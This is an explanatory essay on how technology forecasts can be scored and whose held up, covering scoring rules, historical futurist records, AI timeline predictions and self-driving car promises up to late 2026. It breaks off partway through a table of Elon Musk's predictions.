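# Whose technology forecasts have held up: executives, academics or forecasters

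## How can a technology forecast be scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what will change as a result. Over roughly the past fifteen years, company heads, university researchers, surveyed experts and trained forecasters have all put dates or probabilities on self-driving cars, job automation and milestones in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can check whose forecasts held up. Checking is difficult, largely because these groups make different kinds of statements.

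Executives usually predict when a product will arrive, such as next year or by 2020. Academic studies of automation tend to estimate exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that a technology could in principle take over, often without giving a date.

Expert surveys mostly produce a median year. In the simplest version, each respondent names the year by which a milestone has an even chance of arriving, and the organisers publish the middle answer. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom that found a roughly 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (broadly, machines that can do people's work as well as people can) by mid-century. The review also warns that the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can change the answers. AI Impacts, a research project, runs the best-known recurring surveys, which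 it sends to published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round.

Forecasting platforms and tournaments collect probabilities. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can post probabilities on open questions and be scored once the answers are known. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a 2022 contest in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known.

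The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is something between a survey and a tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly rounds of questions, which 339 experts answer with probabilities and quantities. Because the panel stays roughly the same, the organisers can repeat a question later and see whose forecasts have changed, as they did in 2026 with *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

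### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because three in ten such events should fail to happen. The most natural check is calibration across many forecasts, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sorts forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and counts how many of the events in each bin happened.

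Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and is right about both frequencies, is also calibrated and more useful. A good score must therefore also reward forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

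Forecasts stated as probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, (p − o)², averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In the rainy town, the lazy forecaster averages 0.21 and the better one 0.17.

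In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds suggest taking the square root of the Brier score, because squared probabilities are awkward to read. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a test that compares human and AI forecasters. Its square root is about 0.29, which is what a person would get by giving a 71% chance to everything that happened and a 29% chance to everything that didn't.

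The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. That number is negative or zero, so it's convenient to drop the minus sign, which makes lower scores better, as with the Brier score. A forecast that gave 100% to what happened gets 0, and always saying 50% gets 0.69. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened gets infinity, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

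Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a simple score that lacks this property, which awards forecasters the probability they put on the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% can expect 0.72 points under that rule, while one who exaggerates and says 5% can expect 0.80. Under the log score, the forecaster who says 17% has the higher expected score.

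The Brier and log scores can disagree about which forecaster did better, as an invented example shows. A bold forecaster and a cautious one answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether a certain rocket will reach orbit or a certain drug will win approval. They favour the same answer every time, but the bold forecaster gives each favoured answer a probability of 99% and the cautious one gives it 70%. Nine of those answers turn out right, and the tenth is wrong because the rocket explodes before reaching orbit.

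| Forecaster | Probability on each favoured answer | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| Cautious | 70% | 0.130 | 0.441 |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Always undecided | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The bold forecaster has the better Brier score but the worse log score. That forecaster's log penalty is about 3.1 points lower in total on the nine hits, but 3.4 points higher on the rocket (4.6 against 1.2). Had the bold forecaster said 99.9% each time, the Brier score would have barely changed (0.100), but the log score would have risen to 0.692, about the same as for saying 50% each time. Neither forecaster was calibrated, and someone who said 90% each time would have beaten both on either score.

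The choice of scoring rule can change how real forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events. A forecaster who tended to give extreme probabilities ranked third by the Brier score and last by the log score, while the person ranked fourth by Brier was first by log. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

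The better score depends on what the forecasts are for. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot. The Brier score barely changes between those two forecasts. For ordinary questions in the middle of the range, the Brier score is easier to work with, and one very wrong forecast can't dominate the overall score.

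### Scoring a bare date

These methods don't work on a forecast like "next year", which has no stated probability. An executive who says that a product will arrive next year might mean that it's nearly certain, more likely than not, or possible if everything goes well. An outsider could assume a probability, say 90%, and compute a Brier score, but the score would depend mostly on that assumption.

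Forecasting platforms avoid this problem by asking for a probability distribution. On a Metaculus date question, the forecaster assigns probabilities across possible dates, and the score depends on how much probability falls near the date the event occurs. Executives almost never provide anything like this.

One can keep a ledger that lists, for each promise, the date it was made, the date promised, the date the technology arrived, and the delay. Suppose a company head says in January 2020 that a product will ship by the end of 2021, and it ships at the end of June 2025. The horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it is about) was two years and the delay three and a half, so the work took nearly three times as long as promised. Recording this is much more informative than marking the forecast "wrong", because a forecast that missed by two weeks would get the same mark. If the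 product still hasn't shipped, the delay is listed as "at least" the time since the promised date. Leaving such entries out would be a serious mistake, because the longest delays tend to be the ones that haven't ended yet.

The ledger also works for the median years from surveys. But unlike a promise, which is supposed to come true, a median should be too early about half the time and too late about half the time. A survey median that misses by a year in either direction may therefore reflect good judgement, while an executive whose promises always miss on the same side has a bias.

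### Two baselines to beat

A Brier score of 0.15, or a delay of two years, means little without a comparison. Two simple forecasting rules provide one. The "nothing changes" rule repeats the latest observed value, while trend extrapolation continues the average past change per year. The textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods* describes trend extrapolation as drawing a line between the first and last observations and extending it.

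Suppose the best AI system's scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) were 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% over four successive years. Assuming no change gives a forecast of 50% for two years later, and extending the trend gives 70%. For a yes-or-no question, the natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened before.

Professionals can struggle to beat these crude rules. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites a 1984 study by Schnaars of 98 series of consumer product sales, in which the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Morlidge in which half of the business forecasts across several companies did no better than no change. Individual participants in XPT failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely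 events or slow-moving quantities, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out.

A forecast of "nothing changes" is wrong only when a technological breakthrough arrives, so it scores better in years with fewer breakthroughs. Trend extrapolation has a different weakness, because its result depends on the scale someone chooses. The line in the benchmark example passes 100% if it is continued for six years. Kučinskas and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they extrapolated the date at which AI forecasters would catch up with superforecasters. Switching from the Brier score to their rescaled version of it moved the date from March to May 2027, using the same data.

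### Capability, deployment and impact

A technology forecast can be about capability (what the technology can do), deployment (how widely people use it) or impact (what it changes in society). XPT participants answered a capability question about whether an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. LEAP's question about what share of US ride-hailing trips will be in autonomous vehicles by 2030 is about deployment. XPT's question about labour force participation in rich countries in 2030 is about impact.

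The same person can be right about a technology's capability and badly wrong about its deployment or impact. Self-driving cars may be able to cross a city years before they carry a noticeable share of passengers. Taxi drivers' employment may change later still, or hardly at all if cheaper rides bring in more customers. Regulation, cost and habit slow deployment without affecting capability. The exposure estimates in academic studies are especially easy to misread. "Machines could do 40% of these tasks" is a claim about capability, and a reader who takes it as a forecast of job losses is adding a claim about impact that the study may never have made.

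### Traps in comparing groups

Even with good scores, a comparison between executives, academics and forecasters can go wrong, most often because they answered different questions. Somebody who knows only the base rate will get a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains every other day and 0.09 in one where it rains one day in ten. The difference reflects the climate, not skill. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters who choose their own questions can look good just by picking easy ones. To correct for this, it compares people within each question by subtracting the average score on that question and dividing by the spread. Metaculus's peer score similarly measures each forecaster against everyone else on the same question. Neither method can include an executive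 who never answered the question.

Horizon causes a related problem. Questions about next month are generally easier than questions about the next decade, so a superforecaster's record on the former doesn't automatically carry over to the latter. Long-range forecasters also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe that field as one with "slow accuracy feedback". (Tetlock is the psychologist whose earlier scoring of political experts found many of them doing little better than simple rules.)

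People also tend to quote the predictions that came true and forget the ones that didn't, and anyone who predicts often enough will get some right. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get all ten right. The only real protection is to choose which forecasts to score before looking at the outcomes, using a fixed rule such as including everything a person said about self-driving cars in a given period.

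A forecast as vague as "AI will transform medicine soon" can't be proved wrong. A usable forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it came true. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* (2026) also requires an exact deadline and a stated probability. Even careful projects can misdescribe what they measured. A LEAP question on the pace of AI progress asked panelists what percentage of the panel would pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, but the organisers presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different quantities, because every panelist could expect a quarter of the panel to pick "rapid" without any of them believing that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance.

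An aggregate forecast, such as the median of a panel, usually beats most of the panel's members because their errors partly cancel. Comparing one company head with the median of a large survey therefore favors the survey, even if its members are no better at forecasting. A fairer comparison would be between the company head and a typical respondent, or between the survey median and the median of many company heads.

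Finally, there may be too few outcomes to tell skill from luck. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for getting the odds wrong. For an event with a true chance of 50% and a forecast of 60%, the terms are 0.25 and 0.01. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster who is off by ten points in this way still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities, and that over 400 questions the chance falls to 2%.

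His rule of thumb is that when two ordinary forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, a gap in their average Brier scores over 100 questions should exceed 0.02 before anyone takes it seriously. For the 38 XPT questions resolved so far, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.03.

That calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and on AI they often aren't. Several of XPT's AI questions were about how well language models would do on different tests. If language models improve faster than people expected, the results will all differ from the forecasts in the same direction, and four questions will provide little more information than one. Similarly, if an executive promises the same car every January for six years, those promises shouldn't be counted as six independent forecasts.

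## How accurate were technology forecasts before the current AI boom?

Before about 2015, few people who wrote about future technology put probabilities on their forecasts, so researchers can't calculate Brier scores for most of them. They usually report a hit rate instead, which is the share of forecasts that came true. This measure is crude because it ignores how sure the forecaster was, and anyone can raise it by predicting the obvious. Published hit rates run from 3% to 94%, and much of that variation comes from differences between graders rather than between forecasters.

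### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

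In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it might still come true. About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, mining by nuclear explosion and inexpensive missile defence.

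Muehlhauser thinks it's hard to say whether 45% is good, since nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred innovations. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise. They said they shared the optimism behind 90% to 95% of the forecasts, which could mean they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they found most of them plausible. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the same book lists 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the hundred likelier innovations should all have been above 83%.

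If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. The exact figure is unreliable, because the book's wording is loose and they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they seem overconfident on almost any reading of the book.

### Computers were easier to forecast than other things

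The average was 45%, but accuracy differed greatly between fields. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could see the trend and extend it.

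In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) looked at the same list and pointed out that somebody in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life would have expected far more than people got, because those trends stopped. That person would have expected too little only in electronics. Trend extrapolation was thus a good method for one field and a bad one for most of the others, and it wasn't obvious in 1966 which field it would suit.

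Military forecasts show a similar split. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from 1990s publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast could score 1 only if the technology existed somewhere in the world as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in at least experimental use.

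The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets did worst, at 0.50. A gap this large between the two broad groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if half marks count as failures).

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws a distinction that may explain the pattern. Some goals need only "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, while others need an insight that nobody has had yet. The paper's best example of grind is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a fairly smooth curve, but nobody has a comparable curve for insights.

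A forecaster who correctly predicts how a technology's cost will change can still be wrong about how people will use it. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, cites Patrick Dixon, who in the late 1990s roughly foresaw how cheap telephone lines would become. Dixon concluded that most households in rich countries would soon have several. His forecast was decent on cost but bad on deployment, because people bought mobile phones instead.

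### Horizon and method

According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, led a 2012 study for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense on what accurate forecasts have in common. The study warned against forecasts without dates, measurable quantities or testable events. Mullins also co-wrote *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons better than long ones.

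Kott and Perconti report that about 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at eleven years or more. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so one made in 2000 about 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. Distant forecasts did much worse even though this rule gives them more leeway in years.

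The military forecasts' score of 0.76 at twenty years and more is probably due mostly to how they were graded. Suppose someone in 1996 expected a certain drone by 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's graders would give the forecast full marks because the drone exists, but it would fail under the 30% rule because 2005 is about eight years too early to count.

Kott and Perconti also discarded statements too vague to grade and rewrote "possible, if research goes well" as a flat assertion. Their list contains contradictory forecasts, such as one that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that laser weapons won't be available on ground or air platforms. When they instead counted how many of the 81 forecasts pointed to a research direction that still looked promising, the score rose to 89%.

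The largest gap, as they acknowledge, is that they didn't count new technologies that no one on their list had predicted. None of the hit rates in this literature include such surprises, so an army could prepare for every correct forecast and still lose to a weapon that no one on the list had predicted.

Comparing one person's forecasts over different time horizons is a cleaner test of how horizon affects accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers later graded both sets. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, true and false verdicts were about equally common for the 2009 predictions, while false verdicts outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for the 2019 predictions.

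Luu objects that the 2019 figures add up ratings from volunteers who chose which predictions to rate, so they don't show what share of the predictions came true. The twenty-year record looks even worse when Luu uses the average rating of each prediction, with only 3 of 105 rounding to "true" and 32 at or close to "false".

Kurzweil's record also shows that a quantitative method doesn't prevent bad forecasts if the numbers are wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would be more than a year. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Extending the measured trend would have given a much more accurate forecast.

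### Graders who disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when they aren't famous for having been right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction essays, books and interviews for predictions, and contractors marked each one right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

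| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the unclear cases | Hit rate if unclear cases are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how surprising it would have been at the time. Of the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right and Clarke 14 out of 24, but Heinlein only 1 out of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

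Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the three novelists "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky takes this as a reason not to dismiss long-range AI forecasts, because the people making them put in far more work than the novelists put into their offhand guesses.

Luu thinks Karnofsky overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because near misses are still misses and leaving them out makes the record look better. Arb's contractors also gave credit for passages that Luu wouldn't call predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Luu also argues that the extra work in a long report doesn't make its stated probability better than a guess if that probability depends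 mainly on one guessed input.

Luu started his own review from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Dixon's were right 10% of the time, Kurzweil's 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague to score.

These figures come from a single grader, Luu, who wasn't always equally strict. For example, Luu graded two of Dixon's forecasts differently, though both were too cautious about something that did happen. Dixon expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms, and Luu marked this wrong because far more people ended up doing it. But Luu marked Dixon's forecast that digital cameras would rival film by 2020 as right, although that happened many years earlier.

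Luu also found a few people with better records, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading and 7 or 8 on a generous one. Luu credits their detailed knowledge of their own fields, which may well be the reason. But Luu chose them from memory as people who had been right, so we can't tell from their records how often such knowledge leads to accurate forecasts.

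The two reviews disagree less than they appear to. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score well above the futurists under stricter grading. Asimov and Clarke seem to have been right roughly 30% to 45% of the time, though their predictions were often loosely worded. Whether that record is "fine" depends on how hard the predictions were, and the only evidence on that is Arb's difficulty ratings, which were made decades later.

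### Kurzweil marks his own work

More people have graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 than anyone else's forecasts, and Kurzweil was the first to do so. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct".

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the same chapter of predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also rated them. In the table, "right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true".

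| Grader | What they graded | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, in a wider count | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Luu | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list, for various years | 7% |

Lateness doesn't explain the gap, because Armstrong told the volunteers to count anything that had come true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's deadline. He also told them not to mark a prediction down for being trivial.

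Ambiguous wording explains more of the difference. Armstrong told the volunteers to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil could rely on what he had meant, or on what he later remembered meaning. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers, and to call a product "common" if it was on sale at any price. Definitions like these make a prediction about what most people would own much easier to fulfil.

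Accuracy scores also depend on how graders divide up a text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50% even though its only interesting part was wrong. Splitting can also lower the score. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, a volunteer may record four misses where Kurzweil counts one.

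Some volunteers may not have known what was already on the market, as another reader suggested, and nobody checked. Still, the two groups differed by 12 percentage points, while Kurzweil's 94% is more than 50 points above either. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right for the ten-year predictions.

Kurzweil isn't the only futurist to have scored his own forecasts generously. The futurist who writes the blog AndyHinesight reports that he and his colleagues scored their own old forecasts at about 67%, and that he found it sobering to reread Albright's results for Kahn and Wiener. The comparison proves little because the two sets of forecasts were different, but a self-reported hit rate should be treated as an upper limit.

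### Predictions of human-level AI

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these 95 to the single year in which the person expected human-level AI, using the midpoint of any range.

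Armstrong and Sotala reported that predicted dates for AI varied widely, with some predictions fifty years apart, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 predictions, and non-experts did so in 13 of 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed by the time of their report followed a similar pattern.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and several AI researchers appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed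 that they had made the error, but they had already repeated the claim in their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

The predictions differ a lot by occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection with 65 entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field, a group of only six. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that AGI researchers might know something the others don't, or that only optimists choose to work on AGI.

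None of this shows which group is more accurate, because every forecast whose date had passed was wrong and the rest could not yet be checked. The 2014 paper also describes two older AI forecasts that can now be judged. In 1955 four leading computer scientists and mathematicians proposed that ten people working for a summer at Dartmouth College could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, which turned out to be far harder. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues admit that any sensible observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group. But they chose these two forecasts because both were famous, and an outsider who was wrong about AI in 1965 would be much less likely to be remembered.

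Past predictions partly support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. In a reanalysis that Armstrong supplied for Grace's correction, 36% of all predictions were for AI to arrive 10 to 25 years later. The share was 54% among AI researchers working on AGI and 47% among futurists, but only 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts found that the predicted wait was about the same in predictions made before and after 2000, as one would expect if the date kept receding, although most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

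The evidence contradicts a related theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was.

The latest people to say AI will arrive "in twenty years" may be right, even if forecasters habitually say so. If forecasters repeat it every year and AI eventually arrives, the ones who said it twenty years earlier will have been right without having known any more than the rest. A better reason for caution is that the collection consists mostly of people who chose to make a public statement. When AI Impacts compared them with similar people who answered surveys, the survey medians tended to be later, in some cases by about a decade.

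## Who was right about self-driving cars?

Most of the dates that people predicted for self-driving cars have passed, so those forecasts can be checked, unlike most predictions of human-level AI. Whether a forecast was right depends heavily on what counts as a self-driving car. Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human ready to take over, but only within set areas or conditions. A Level 5 car would go anywhere a person could drive. Level 4 taxis, or robotaxis, now carry paying passengers in many American cities, but no company offers a Level 5 car.

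### Where driverless cars stood at the end of 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, is far ahead in the United States. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). California's regulator publishes ride counts, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September. That is about 357,000 a week, and 50% more than a year earlier.

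Waymo grows by adding bounded zones. In October it added almost 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It has also had to cut back service at times. In May 2026 it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and it needed more than two months to bring them back.

Tesla started later. Its paid rides in Austin began on 22 June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Rides without an employee probably began on 22 January 2026. Tesla's safety report on the driverless service starts on that date, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's shareholder meeting. Expansion was slow at first. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared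 to be running without monitors.

Tesla's unsupervised mileage then grew faster, from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't say whether this includes supervised driving. Waymo had passed 200 million by August. Tesla's fleet now has more than 1,300 vehicles and serves eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still carry a safety supervisor.

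The ordinary cars Tesla sells remain at Level 2. In November the company also began offering its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, to a limited group of customers (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Dow (2026) had argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers wouldn't be able to use one at all. Musk said in December that Tesla hadn't finished the software that would let an owner move a stuck Cybercab (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

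### What the executives promised

Carmakers promised driverless cars long before anyone could build one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, has collected many of these promises. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he recounts that General Motors told visitors to the 1939 World's Fair to expect autonomous vehicles by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair.

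The table gives one well-known promise from each of six companies in the recent wave. Delays are counted up to early December 2026, and "still open" means what the company promised hasn't happened.

| Company and date | Promise | Due | What had happened by then | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Trial rides with safety drivers | 3 years |
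| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Driver assistance only | Almost 6 years, still open |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars in high volume for ride-hailing | 2021 | Trials with safety drivers | Almost 5 years, still open |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Trials with safety drivers | 5 years, still open |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Trials with safety drivers | 2½ years, for a small service |
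| Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving Ubers in real use | Mid-2019 | Trials only, after a fatal crash in 2018 | 7 years, still open for its own cars |

The median forecast was for five years ahead, and the median delay is at least another five, so the typical wait has been at least twice as long as promised. These figures understate the failures, because several companies gave up. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, and Ford closed the venture that was building its system. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened a public service in San Francisco but suspended it in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors shut the business down a year later.

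A list compiled before the outcomes were known is better evidence than these six promises. In 2017 Brooks copied 23 predictions by industry leaders from a website that tracked them. Seventeen were due by 2021, including Audi's promise of full autonomy by 2017, and in January 2022 he found that none of the seventeen had come true. By January 2026 his chart had 20 predictions, 18 of them due, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, again counts no successes. He grades strictly, but even a lenient grader would have had to overlook delays of several years to count any as successes.

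Executives have done better with short-term promises about specific cities. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. Brooks lists five more cities that Waymo promised for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and it was operating in all of them by September. Waymo had also named Washington, DC, for 2026, but hadn't opened there by then. These forecasts were about bringing an existing service to new cities, which is much easier to schedule than an invention.

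### Did Elon Musk's forecasts improve?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given more dates than anyone else. In a December 2015 interview, he said a car that could drive itself on any road, in any condition, was about two years away (Korosec, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, 2015). At an investor event in April 2019, he said he felt "very confident" about having robotaxis the following year (Dennin, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). He also said there that Tesla would start building some cars without manual controls in about two years, according to Digital Trends.

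| Date said | Promise | Due | What had happened by then | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination | 2023 | Level 2 only | Almost 3 years, still open |
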